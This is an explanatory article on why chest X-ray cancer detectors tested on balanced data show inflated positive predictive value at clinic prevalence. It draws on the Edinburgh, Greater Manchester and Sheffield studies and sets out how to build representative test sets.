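These counts are an inference, and the abstract of the paper's March 2025 revision, retitled *Leveraging Expert Input for Robust and Explainable AI-Assisted Lung Cancer Detection*, no longer gives an F1. The original code is on GitHub, so someone with access to the scans could rerun the test and check the counts. If the counts are right, the tree did well on the balanced test, but the same error rates give a very different result at the cancer rates found in a clinic.

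### From 50% to 1.4%

Suppose a share *p* of a clinic's patients have lung cancer. The detector correctly flags a share of all patients equal to sensitivity × *p*. It wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*). PPV is the first group divided by both groups together:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

For the tree in a clinic where 1.4% of patients have cancer, this gives

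0.950 × 0.014 / (0.950 × 0.014 + 0.0672 × 0.986) = 0.0133 / 0.0796 = 16.7%

The same calculation is shorter using odds. A flag multiplies the odds of cancer by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 113/8, or about 14. At 50% prevalence, the odds rise from 1 to 14, a probability of 93%. At 1.4% prevalence, they rise from 0.0142 to 0.20, a probability of 17%. The flag is equally strong evidence in both groups, but the probabilities differ because the patients' risks before the test were very different.

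The table applies the tree's sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 scans, one per patient. The 1.4% and 0.6% cancer rates are estimates for X-rays that family doctors request. The 0.042% rate, about 1 in 2,400, comes from a group of unselected patients.

| Prevalence | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms | Healthy scans passed | PPV | NPV | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
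| 50% | 4,748 | 252 | 336 | 4,664 | 93.4% | 94.9% | 0.94 | 94.1% |
| 1.4% | 133 | 7 | 663 | 9,197 | 16.7% | 99.92% | 0.28 | 93.3% |
| 0.6% | 57 | 3 | 668 | 9,272 | 7.9% | 99.97% | 0.15 | 93.3% |
| 0.042% | 4 | Fewer than 1 | 672 | 9,324 | 0.6% | 99.998% | 0.01 | 93.3% |

The number of false alarms is nearly the same in the last three rows, because almost everyone in those clinics is free of cancer. But the number of cancers found falls as prevalence falls. The hospital gets five false alarms for each cancer found at 1.4% prevalence, 12 at 0.6% and about 170 at 0.042%.

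A PPV of 17% is useful, because a one-in-six risk of lung cancer is a good reason to order a CT. It is also higher than the 5.5% that radiologists achieved in NLST's X-ray group. But a hospital that planned its CT capacity around the balanced result would expect about one false alarm for every 14 cancers found, when the actual number would be about 70. At the tree's false-alarm rate, the 2.2 million X-rays that family doctors in England request each year would lead to about 146,000 false alarms.

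Half the flagged patients would have cancer if prevalence were 6.6%. At a prevalence of 1.4%, the detector would need a specificity of 98.6% to reach the same PPV. To keep the balanced test's PPV of 93%, it would need a specificity of 99.9%, or one false alarm per 1,000 patients without cancer instead of one per 15.

A small drop in F1 on a balanced test can mean a large drop in PPV at real cancer rates. If the tree's sensitivity and specificity were both 89%, its balanced F1 would fall from 0.94 to 0.89, but its PPV at 1.4% prevalence would fall from 17% to about 10%.

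### Scores that change with prevalence

A balanced test overstates how reliable a flag is at real cancer rates (PPV) but understates how reliable a clear result is (NPV). On the balanced test, a patient with a clear result would have a 1 in 20 chance of cancer. At 1.4% prevalence, the chance is about 1 in 1,300 if sensitivity stays the same.

Accuracy hardly changes in the table because the tree's sensitivity and specificity happen to be close. Accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by prevalence, so it can change a great deal when they differ. The Edinburgh team also tested CXR-LLaVA, a system that writes reports from chest X-rays, by measuring the share of concepts in the radiologist's report that also appeared in the system's. CXR-LLaVA captured 72.6% across the balanced collection but only 48.3% on the cancer scans. If each scan counted equally, it must have captured about 97% on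 the healthy ones. In a clinic where 1.4% of scans show cancer, its overall score would therefore rise to about 96%, though it would still miss about half the concepts on the cancer scans.

F1 is the least stable of these scores, and a change in prevalence can reverse the ranking of two models. The next table gives the recovered counts for all seven Edinburgh models. A support vector machine draws a boundary between the classes.

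| Model | Concepts | Cancers flagged, of 119 | False alarms, of 119 | F1 on the balanced test | F1 at 1.4% | PPV at 1.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6 | 113 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 17% |
| Support vector machine | 6 | 111 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 21% |
| Small neural network | 6 | 112 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 17% |
| Decision tree | 28 | 98 | 42 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 28 | 63 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 6% |
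| Small neural network | 28 | 61 | 13 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 6% |
| InceptionV3 baseline | None | 101 | 39 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 4% |

With 28 concepts, the decision tree has a much higher balanced F1 than the small neural network. At 1.4% prevalence the neural network scores higher, because the tree raises about three times as many false alarms and these now have the most effect on the score. But the neural network misses about half the cancers, so its higher F1 doesn't make it the better choice. Per 10,000 patients, the 28-concept tree would find about 43 more cancers than the neural network and raise about 2,400 more false alarms, or 55 for each extra cancer. Whether the extra cancers found justify the extra false alarms depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless CT, which F1 doesn't take into account at any prevalence.

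In the team's main comparison, the six-concept tree's advantage over the baseline looks larger at real cancer rates. On the balanced test, the tree scores 0.94 and the baseline 0.78. Per 10,000 patients in a clinic where 1.4% have cancer, the tree would raise 663 false alarms, compared with 3,231 for the baseline, and would find 14 more cancers. The three six-concept models differ by only two cancers and two false alarms, which could easily be chance.

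### A model with the prevalence built in

A detector's probabilities also depend on prevalence. The Edinburgh paper gives an example where the detector attributes its "cancer" result to a mass with more than 99% certainty. If a doctor read 99% as the probability of cancer, the odds formula for a network trained on balanced data would lower it to 58% at 1.4% prevalence.

The team's latest model makes this dependence explicit. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, describe XpertCausal, which reasons from diseases to the signs they cause. It covers 11 concepts and six labels, including suspicious malignancy, pneumonia and "no relevant finding". A radiologist rated each link between a label and a concept as strong, weak or absent, and training then adjusted the strengths without adding new links. The probability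 that concept *k* appears on the scan of a patient with a given set of conditions is

P(concept *k*) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) × Π(1 − ηⱼₖ)

Here ηⱼₖ is the strength of the link from condition *j* to concept *k*, and the product runs over the conditions the patient has. λₖ is the "leak", the chance that the concept appears for some other reason. The formula assumes that each condition can independently make the concept appear, so the concept is absent only if none of them does.

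XpertCausal then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each combination of conditions from the concepts on a scan. It needs a prior for this, which is how common each combination was before the X-ray. Suppose that cancer is the only condition, that its link to "mass" has a strength of 0.73, the average for the model's strong links, and that the leak is 2%. A mass then appears on 1 − 0.98 × 0.27 = 73.5% of cancer scans and 2% of the others. A mass therefore means a 97% chance of cancer if half of all patients have cancer, but a 34% chance if 1.4% do.

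The team estimates the prior from its training data, after using One-Sided Selection to discard scans without a relevant finding. The disease rates in the prior are therefore higher than those in the original archive, let alone in a family doctor's practice. The paper reports an expected calibration error of 0.008, compared with 0.025 for the team's earlier decision-tree design and 0.038 for InceptionV3. But the test scans came from the same reduced collection, so these figures don't show how well the probabilities would match cancer rates in a clinic. A hospital could, however, replace the prior with its own rates without retraining the network.

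### How much 119 healthy scans can show

The PPV of 17% is very uncertain because it is based on only eight false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for a specificity of 111/119 runs from about 87% to 97%. At 1.4% prevalence, that range gives 340 to 1,250 false alarms per 10,000 patients and a PPV of 28% down to 10%, even if the estimated sensitivity is exactly right.

The sensitivity of 113/119 is almost as uncertain, with an interval of 89% to 98%, but PPV changes only from 16% to 17% across that range. When cancer is rare, PPV depends mainly on how often the detector flags people without cancer, and the Edinburgh test measured that on 119 scans.

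Even if the tree had raised no false alarms in the test, its true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. PPV at 1.4% prevalence could then have been as low as 35%. A test with so few healthy scans can't distinguish a detector good enough for a low-prevalence clinic from one that is several times worse.

The same limit applies to choosing a threshold. For half of the scans it flags to be cancers, a hospital would need a threshold with a specificity of 98.6%, or between one and two false alarms in 119 cancer-free scans. One unusual healthy patient in the test set could therefore change the chosen threshold substantially.

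### When the patients change too

Sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't depend directly on prevalence, but clinics where cancer is rarer also see a different mix of patients, so these scores often change there.

Benign nodules are one reason PPV could be lower than 17%, because the Edinburgh test counted flagging them as a success. Horry and colleagues gave 40% as the share of nodules that are cancers. If the same share applies to all lesions, a clinic with 140 cancer patients would also have about 210 patients with a benign lesion. A detector that flags 95% of all lesions would raise about 200 false alarms among them. Total false alarms would rise from 663 to about 850, and PPV would fall to 14%.

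Other diseases could cause more false positives in a real clinic, because the test's cancer-free scans were nearly all normal. If specificity fell to 80%, the positive predictive value at a cancer rate of 1.4% would be 6%.

Sensitivity could fall because the test set contained only lesions that a radiologist had reported. In people with symptoms, X-rays miss about a fifth of lung cancers. Suppose the detector flags 95% of the cancers that radiologists report and none of the others. Its sensitivity is then 76%, and it misses 34 of the 140 cancers instead of seven. PPV falls only to 14%, but the risk of cancer after a clear result rises from 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 270. For a patient with a lasting cough whose X-ray is reported clear, this rise matters more than any change in PPV.

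The team's later results suggest how much a harder mix of patients might affect performance. The 2024 paper doesn't give an AUC, but its counts imply a value of at least 0.886, because the six-concept tree flagged the cancer scan and passed the healthy one in 113 × 111 of the 119 × 119 possible pairs. In the 2026 study, which included patients with pneumonia, heart failure and other conditions, the team's decision-tree design had an average AUC of 0.736 and an average F1 of 0.680 across six labels, compared with 0.683 and 0.612 for InceptionV3.

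The concepts closest to cancer give a fairer comparison with a single cancer score than the six-label average does, since some of the six conditions may be much harder to detect than cancer. The network's AUC was 0.80 for "mass" and 0.81 for "nodular disease", still well below 0.886. The labels had changed along with the patient mix, because the team had stopped using the archive's labels, which it considers noisy, and extracted its own from the reports. Leakage is unlikely to explain the fall, since it would raise the scores. The team kept one image per study to prevent it, but patients with several studies could still appear in both training and test sets. Finding a tumour among other diseases is probably a much harder task than telling lesions from normal lungs.

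### What balanced tests are good for

One advantage of a balanced test is that it needs far fewer X-rays to measure sensitivity. In a clinic with 1.4% prevalence, a random sample of 238 X-rays would contain about three cancers, too few for a useful estimate. To collect 119 cancers without selecting patients, the team would have needed about 8,500 X-rays at 1.4% prevalence, 20,000 at 0.6% and 280,000 at 0.042%, and would have had to find out whether each patient had cancer. If experts must check every X-ray against CT or follow-up and can check only 238, an even split is close to the best way to measure sensitivity and specificity together.

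A balanced test is also a fair way to compare models on the same scans. The six-concept tree correctly classified 31 more of the 119 healthy scans as healthy than the baseline did, and found 12 more cancers. The difference in specificity is about five standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. Prevalence can't reverse the ranking when one model has both higher sensitivity and higher specificity, but it can when each model is better on one of the two, or when researchers rank the models by F1. The result applies only to the kinds of patient in the test.

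Comparisons between papers are much weaker. Golkarieh, Kiashemshaki and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced U-Net Architectures with CNN Backbones for Automated Lung Cancer Detection*, used CT images from a hospital in Bangladesh. Their source had 1,050 images with cancer and 416 normal ones, so they discarded 634 cancer images to balance the classes. Their best network was 99.1% accurate, which they compare favourably with other studies' results. But accuracy depends on the class mix. A system that called everything cancer would have scored 72% on the original images and 50% on the balanced set.

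The paper concludes that the method could improve diagnostic precision and reduce radiologists' workload. Its reported recall of 99.74% and accuracy of 99.1% imply a specificity of about 98.5%. At 1.4% prevalence, the PPV would be 48%, so about half the flagged patients would not have cancer. The reported F1 of 99.42% implies a slightly higher specificity of 99.1%, and a PPV of 61%. The accuracy and F1 scores don't quite agree, perhaps because the team averaged them over five rounds of testing. This difference of about half a percentage point in specificity would be easy to miss on a balanced test, but it changes the PPV by 13 points at 1.4% prevalence.

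Publishing the four counts from the confusion matrix could prevent most of the misunderstanding. Any hospital could then calculate PPV at its own cancer rate and judge from the number of healthy scans how far to trust the result. The Edinburgh team could also have made the estimate much more precise with little extra work, because its labels came from software and it had already discarded thousands of healthy scans to balance the training data. Testing on about 2,400 of those scans would have measured a specificity of 93% to within one percentage point and narrowed the range for PPV at a 1.4% cancer rate from 10–28% to about 15–19%. That range would still have been too optimistic, because the healthy scans showed no other diseases.

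## Building a test set that represents the clinic

The most reliable way to include other diseases in a test set in the right proportions is to take every eligible patient seen between two dates instead of selecting scans, run the detector on their X-rays, and find out later who had cancer.

### Decisions to make before the first X-ray

A test set should start from the detector's intended use, which determines whose X-rays belong in it. *Prevalence of AI findings on Chest X-ray in patients with lung cancer*, a large British study, found that the software classed 63.5% of X-rays from emergency departments as abnormal, but only 43.0% of those from general practice. A detector tested on emergency patients, such as those in MIMIC-CXR, may therefore have a quite different false-alarm rate among general-practice patients. The software's task also matters, because a false alarm is a minor problem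 if it only moves an X-ray up the reporting queue, but a much more serious one if it sends someone for a CT.

The rules for including patients should use only what the clinic knows when it takes the X-ray, such as the patient's age and who requested it. Restricting the test to patients who also had a CT would give firmer diagnoses, but doctors order CTs mainly when a patient's X-ray or symptoms worry them. In *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008) describe this kind of selection as good clinical practice but a bad starting point for research.

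The team should then fix the threshold and the software version using other patients from the same clinic, because a threshold set elsewhere may not suit the clinic's images. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish breast-screening images. With thresholds set on images from GE machines, the systems produced 63% to 442% more false alarms on images from Philips machines. With thresholds set on Philips images, they found 13% to 33% fewer cancers on GE images.

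The reference standard needs a time limit. A cancer registry can show who was diagnosed after the X-ray, but the team has to decide how long afterwards a diagnosis still counts as a miss. In Schurz and colleagues' mammography data, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 93% with 12 months of follow-up to 73% with 24, 54% with 36 and 33% with 48. Longer follow-up adds tumours that were tiny or absent at the time of the mammogram. Shorter follow-up favours the radiologists, because the cancers diagnosed soon afterwards are mostly those they spotted. For chest X-rays of people with symptoms, a year is a reasonable main period, with a second result at two years to show how much the choice matters.

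Cancers that don't show on the X-ray should count in the main result, because they are part of a patient's risk after a clear result. A separate figure for visible cancers is useful to developers, because software can't find a tumour that left no trace on the image. In *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023) tested a consecutive series from Sheffield and reported a sensitivity of 61% for all cancers and 68% for visible ones.

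### How many X-rays the test needs

The number of cancers limits the precision of sensitivity. If a test includes *n* cancers and the detector finds a share *s* of them, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly

1.96 × √[*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*]

on either side of *s*. With 100 cancers and a sensitivity of 80%, that is about eight percentage points each way. Halving the margin takes nearly four times as many cancers.

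| Prevalence | X-rays for 100 cancers (±8 points) | X-rays for 384 cancers (±4 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 7,100 | 27,400 |
| 0.6% | 16,700 | 64,000 |
| 0.042% | 238,000 | 914,000 |

These figures are averages, so a team that collects 7,100 X-rays at 1.4% prevalence has about an even chance of getting fewer than 100 cancers. It would need about 8,400 X-rays to be 95% sure of reaching 100. Specificity is much easier to measure, because even the smallest of these tests would include about 7,000 cancer-free patients, enough to estimate a specificity of 80% to within one percentage point.

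Measuring sensitivity in a subgroup takes more cancers than most teams expect. If 25 of the 100 cancers are in women under 65 and the detector finds 20 of them, the interval for that group runs from about 61% to 91%. The team should therefore choose a few important subgroups in advance, defined by factors such as age, X-ray machine and tumour size, and report an interval for each. If an interval is wide, readers will at least know that the test can't show whether the detector works equally well for everyone.

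Collecting this many X-rays from family doctors' patients is feasible. The seven hospital trusts in the Greater Manchester study collected 13,802 such X-rays in two months, so 7,100 would take them about a month and 16,700 about ten weeks. Follow-up would take another year. At 0.042% prevalence, though, the same trusts would need almost three years to collect enough X-rays to include 100 cancers.

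Two other designs need fewer X-rays or less follow-up, but each gives something up.

| Design | Patients | How the team gets PPV | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive cohort | Everyone eligible | Directly from the counts | Few cancers for its size |
| Enriched sample with known sampling fractions | All the cancers in such a cohort and a random share of the other patients | By weighting the counts | Still needs the outcome for the whole cohort |
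| Separate cohorts | Cancers from one source, referrals from another | By assuming a prevalence | The groups may differ in other ways |

### Sampling the healthy patients and weighting them back

If the hospital with 10,000 X-rays and 100 cancers keeps all the cancers but only 900 of the 9,900 other patients, chosen at random, the sampling fraction for those other patients is 900/9,900, or 1 in 11. Each of the 900 therefore stands for 11 patients and gets a weight of 11.

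| | Count in the sample | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, flagged | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Cancer, not flagged | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| No cancer, flagged | 90 | 11 | 990 |
| No cancer, not flagged | 810 | 11 | 8,910 |

The weights lower PPV from 80/170 (47%) to 80/1,070 (7.5%), the same as in the full cohort. A real sample would rarely match so exactly. Uncertainty in the number of false alarms alone gives a PPV range of about 6.3% to 9.0%, compared with 7.1% to 7.9% if the hospital had tested everyone.

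Biesheuvel and colleagues checked the method on 1,295 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, of whom 289 had one. They kept all 289 and repeatedly drew random samples of the rest. A standard blood test had a PPV of 30% in the full group, and the weighted samples also gave a median of 30%. Without weighting, the PPV calculated from the counts in their samples with equal numbers of patients with and without a clot would be 60%.

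Metrics of how well a model ranks patients may also need weighting, especially when the outcome is a diagnosis years later. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* tested a breast-cancer risk model using the C-index, which is similar to the AUC but handles outcomes that develop over time. The C-index was 0.65 in the full cohort but 0.61 in the unweighted samples.

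Weighting works only if every cancer-free patient had a known, nonzero chance of selection. The Edinburgh team's "No Finding" rule excluded patients with pneumonia, so weighting could not correct for their absence.

The design also saves less work than it seems to, because the hospital has to know who had cancer in the whole cohort before it can sample, and running software on another 9,000 X-rays takes little work. It saves much more when people have to read the images. At a minute per X-ray, a radiologist being compared with the detector would spend about 17 hours on the 1,000 sampled X-rays and 167 hours on all 10,000.

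### Separate cohorts: the Greater Manchester study

Bramley and colleagues measured sensitivity and specificity on two different groups. The software they studied, from Annalise.ai, can mark 124 findings on an X-ray, none of which is "cancer". Each hospital has to choose which findings move an X-ray to the front of the reporting queue, and the study aimed to guide that choice.

To measure sensitivity, the team linked the regional cancer registry to the X-ray archive and found 1,282 patients with lung cancer and an abnormal X-ray within six months of diagnosis. To measure specificity, it used 13,802 consecutive X-rays that family doctors had requested in June and July 2024. The software analysed these without its results being shown to the clinicians. Nobody checked which of the 13,802 patients had cancer, and the team assumed that 1% of them, or 138, did.

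The team tried three settings. With 32 findings selected, the software flagged 95.9% of the known cancers. At that rate, it would flag 132 of the assumed 138. It flagged 2,987 referrals in total, so 2,855 would be false alarms. That gives a specificity of 1 − 2,855/13,664 = 79.1% and a PPV of 132/2,987 = 4.4%.

| Findings selected | Sensitivity | Referrals flagged | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
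| 18, much more common in the cancer group | 90.8% | 10.8% | 90.0% | 8.4% |
| 32, chosen after clinical review | 95.9% | 21.6% | 79.1% | 4.4% |
| 41, all those rated high priority | 97.3% | 37.9% | 62.7% | 2.6% |

Bramley and colleagues prefer the middle setting. Compared with the 18-finding setting, it flags about 1,500 more X-rays and catches seven more of the 138 cancers, or roughly 210 extra flags per additional cancer. The 41-finding setting flags another 2,250 X-rays and catches about two more cancers, or over 1,100 extra flags for each. Because a flag leads to an earlier reading rather than a CT, 210 may be acceptable. But prioritising X-rays has little benefit when more than a third of the queue is flagged.

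The assumed prevalence barely affects the specificity estimate, because nearly all the referrals are free of cancer whatever the exact rate. When Bramley and colleagues varied the assumption from 0.5% to 2%, specificity at the middle setting moved only from 78.7% to 79.9%. They take this as support for their modelled estimates in general, but PPV depends far more on prevalence. By the same arithmetic, it would be 2.2% at a prevalence of 0.5% and 8.9% at 2%. Linking the 13,802 patients to the cancer registry a year later would replace the assumed prevalence with a count of actual cancers. It would also turn the referral group into a consecutive cohort, with enough cancers to measure sensitivity to within about seven percentage points.

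The choice of cancers is a more serious limitation. The team left out every patient whose original X-ray report described no abnormality needing follow-up. That makes sense for a tool that reorders a queue, because reading an X-ray sooner won't help if the radiologist then reports it as clear. But the excluded group includes visible cancers that were overlooked as well as invisible ones, so 95.9% is the sensitivity for cancers that radiologists already find.

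If 1.4% of the referrals had cancer, there would be 55 patients with overlooked cancers in addition to the 138 already counted. If the software flagged those 55 no more often than anyone else, its sensitivity at the middle setting would fall to 75%, and the risk of cancer after a clear result would rise from about 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 220. The software might do better on the overlooked cancers, but the study can't show whether it does.

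Breast screening gives an idea of how much the choice of cancers in a test set can affect a comparison. *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers 1,718 cancers that British screening caught and 293 that appeared between screening rounds, after a clear result. The AI flagged 86% of the cancers caught by screening and 32% of those that appeared later, while the first human reader flagged 91% and 7%. The reader's detection rate is therefore five points higher than the AI's on the cancers that screening caught, but almost the same when all the cancers are counted (79% for the reader and 78% for the AI).

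The patients with cancer were also older, averaging 71.4 years compared with 59.5 for the referrals. A consecutive cohort would also have an age gap, because people with lung cancer are older than a clinic's other patients. The gap is more of a concern for choosing the findings. Curved spines and thinning bones were also more common in the cancer group, which Bramley and colleagues attributed to age. Some of the lung findings could be partly signs of age too, in which case the software would raise more false alarms among older patients than the overall specificity suggests. Results by age group would show whether it does.

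Other differences between the groups are harder to judge. The cancers date from 2020 to 2022 and the referrals from 2024. The cancer group could also include patients whose X-rays were not requested by a family doctor, and those who reach hospital as emergencies may have larger tumours that are easier to detect. In Schurz and colleagues' mammography study, thresholds set on cancers from an earlier period and healthy women from a later one, the combination that resembles Manchester's, changed the false-alarm rate by between −13% and +6%. The reverse combination raised it by 87% to 130%. Nobody could have safely predicted which combination would have the smaller effect.

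The team also chose the findings and measured their performance on the same patients, and the paper describes the result as calibration rather than independent validation. This probably inflated the measured performance only slightly, because the sample included 1,282 cancers. Commercial interests are another reason to repeat the study elsewhere. The authors include staff of Annalise.ai and of Sectra, whose platform ran the software, and the supplier helped sort the findings into priority groups.

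A design from breast screening avoids some of these problems. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* describes a representative set of 26,000 women, 526 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, and a separate set containing only cancers. The representative set provides a real prevalence, and the cancer-only set makes estimates more precise for each type of cancer, including those that screening had missed.

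### When only flagged patients get a CT

When clinicians can see a detector's results, they will send many of the flagged patients for a CT but few of the others, so cancers among the others may go undiagnosed. This verification bias makes sensitivity look too high.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100, of whom 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people who had a biopsy, sensitivity is 50/55 = 91% and specificity is 35/60 = 58%.

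The usual correction assumes that the people without a biopsy have cancer at the same rate as those with one and the same scan result:

- abnormal scan: 100 × 50/75 = 67 cancers
- normal scan: 400 × 5/40 = 50 cancers

Sensitivity is then 67/117 = 57%, and specificity is 350/383 = 91%. The scan misses 43% of the cancers, although it had seemed to catch nearly all of them.

This correction depends heavily on a few patients. Five of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan found cancer. If only two had, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, rising to 87% with one and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which a tenth had a biopsy and the true AUC was 0.75. The corrected AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 in the middle 95% of runs.

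Chest X-rays are an especially bad case because missed cancers are so rare. The detector in the 10,000-patient example has a true sensitivity of 80% and leaves 8,930 people unflagged, 20 of whom have cancer. If the hospital gave a CT to 500 of the unflagged people at random, it would expect to find about one of the 20 cancers. It would find none one time in three, and would then estimate the sensitivity at 100%. Finding one would give an estimate of 82%, and finding two would give 69%.

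PPV is safer because it stays unbiased if the decision to verify depends only on the test result (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011, *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*). It becomes biased if doctors choose which flagged patients to scan based on symptoms or smoking history.

Following up the unflagged patients through a registry avoids the small-sample problem, but the registry records a tumour only if someone diagnoses it. A CT can find a slow-growing tumour that would not have caused symptoms for years. The study then uses different definitions of cancer for flagged and unflagged patients, which de Groot and colleagues call differential verification. They advise reporting the results separately for each reference standard.

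Silent testing avoids most of this problem because the detector doesn't influence who gets a CT. The radiologist's report still does, so a cancer that only the detector flagged counts as a false alarm until someone diagnoses it. This is another reason to follow patients for at least a year.

### What the reporting guidelines require

Three current guidelines cover studies of this kind. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers diagnostic tests. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) covers imaging. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that estimate a patient's risk. The STARD-AI column below follows *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

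| What authors must report | STARD-AI | CLAIM | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Whether the series was consecutive, random or convenience | The same | Setting and eligibility criteria |
| Match with the clinic | Whether the data have the distribution of disease expected in the intended population | How well the data fit the intended use and target population | How representative the data are, and how training and test data differ |
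| Class imbalance | No separate item | How the team addressed it, with suitable metrics | Why and how the team corrected it, and any recalibration |
| Test size | Intended size and the reason for it | The same | Why the size was sufficient |
| Results | Cross-tabulation with the reference standard, and intervals | Confusion matrix, intervals and subgroups | Intervals and key subgroups |

Several of these items would have helped readers of the Edinburgh paper. A confusion matrix would have shown whether the team had swapped precision and recall. STARD-AI also requires authors to list the other diagnoses among patients without the target condition, which would have shown that the healthy group had almost no other diagnoses.

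But these are rules for reporting, and a team can follow them with a poor test set. Collins and colleagues say test data should represent the population in which doctors will use the model, but also state that their checklist does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. A study with 119 cancers and 119 normal scans could comply with all three guidelines by describing its sampling and admitting that no clinic has that mix. None of the checklists has an item that requires PPV at the clinic's own prevalence.

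## How detectors performed on unselected patients

Sheffield Teaching Hospitals has twice run commercial detectors on consecutive chest X-rays that family doctors requested between July 2020 and February 2021. Maiter and colleagues published the first test in 2023, which covered only Samsung's Auto Lung Nodule Detection. Earlier tests of that product had used 800 X-rays from four datasets, and three-quarters of the X-rays had a cancerous nodule. In those tests, its sensitivity ranged from 51% to 79%, with 0.10 to 0.30 false marks per image.

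On 5,722 Sheffield X-rays, the detector found 61% of the cancers and made 0.18 false marks per image, both in line with the earlier tests. But its positive predictive value (PPV) was 5.6%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would have been 92% on a test set made up of three-quarters cancer cases.

If every flag from the software had led to a CT, the hospital would have done 999 scans to find 56 of the 92 cancers. Acting on the radiologists' reports instead would have taken 171 scans and found 61. Low prevalence doesn't explain the difference, because the radiologists read the same X-rays. About 70% of the software's false alarms involved normal anatomy, such as the end of the first rib, which radiologists easily dismiss.

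### Seven products on the same patients

In May 2026 the Sheffield team published a head-to-head comparison of seven products in *Radiology*. It used one X-ray from each of 5,235 patients in the same period. The products were Annalise Enterprise CXR, ChestView, InferRead DR Chest, TechCare Chest, ChestEye, qXR and Rayscape CXR (Hall, 2026, *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software*). All seven have the CE mark required for sale in the European Union, but only qXR has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration.

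The hospital's lung cancer team had confirmed cancer in 1.6% of the patients by August 2021. The tumour was visible on the X-ray in hindsight in 72 patients (1.4%), and only those 72 are counted as cancers in the main results.

| Measure | Lowest device | Highest device | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (six devices) | 0.80 | 0.94 | None |
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
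| PPV | 1.5% | 28.4% | About 37% |
| NPV | 98.7% | 99.7% | About 99.4% |
| False positives beyond the radiologists' | 10 | 2,039 | None |

The "lowest" and "highest" columns each contain figures from several devices. The radiologists' PPV of 37% is calculated from their sensitivity and specificity. They reported a tumour in 43 of the 72 patients with a visible cancer and in about 72 of the other 5,163, so 43 of their roughly 115 positive reports were correct.

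The Sheffield team attributes the spread between devices to "inherent differences in model performance rather than prevalence effects", since the pattern was similar in all the patients and in the 72 with visible cancer. All seven devices analysed the same X-rays, so prevalence can't explain the differences between them, though it does explain why even the best PPV was low. On a balanced test set, the device with a PPV of 28.4% would have scored about 97% if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The device with a PPV of 1.5% would have scored about 52%, when guessing would score 50%, and it would be close to guessing on any other test set too.

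"Inherent" may be too strong, though, because the results also depend on the makers' thresholds and on which findings from each product's own list the team counted as a tumour. In Greater Manchester, Bramley and colleagues found that one product flagged from 11% to 38% of X-rays, depending on the findings selected.

Thresholds also help to explain why the devices agreed so little. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* gives a Fleiss kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A device that flags two patients in five can't agree much with one that flags two in a hundred, even if both rank the patients in the same order. Devices differed significantly in 39 of 44 comparisons of sensitivity, specificity and PPV, which depend on the threshold, and in nine of 15 comparisons of AUC, which doesn't.

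### The weakest device and one of the best

In the published ranges, the lowest specificity (58.9%), PPV (1.5%), NPV (98.7%) and overall accuracy (58.7%) all fit a single device that flagged about 2,120 people without a visible cancer and found about 32 of the 72 cancers. Flagging the same number of patients at random would find 30 cancers on average. A flag from this device raised a patient's risk from 1.4% to 1.5%, and a clear result lowered it to 1.3%.

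This was probably the one device that gave no continuous score. A sensitivity of 44% with so many false alarms would limit the AUC to about 0.77, and the other six devices all had AUCs of at least 0.80.

The highest NPV, 99.7%, was possible only if the device missed no more than 17 of the cancers and had a specificity of at least 88%. At least one device therefore found 12 or 13 more visible cancers than the radiologists reported, with at most about 540 more false alarms. That is no more than about 40 false alarms for each extra cancer. A hospital might accept this if the device only prompts a second look at the X-ray, but it would mean a lot of CTs if each alarm led to one.

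The team estimated costs for the worst case, in which every extra false positive leads to a CT. At about £120 per CT, the total for these 5,235 patients ranged from £1,200 to £244,000, depending on the device. If the same rates held for the 2.2 million X-rays that family doctors in England request each year, one device would add about 4,000 CTs a year and another about 860,000.

Other diseases accounted for a median of 71% of the false alarms across the seven devices, whereas the Samsung product's false alarms had a different main cause. A test set whose cancer-free scans are all normal would leave out most of the patients whose scans triggered these errors.

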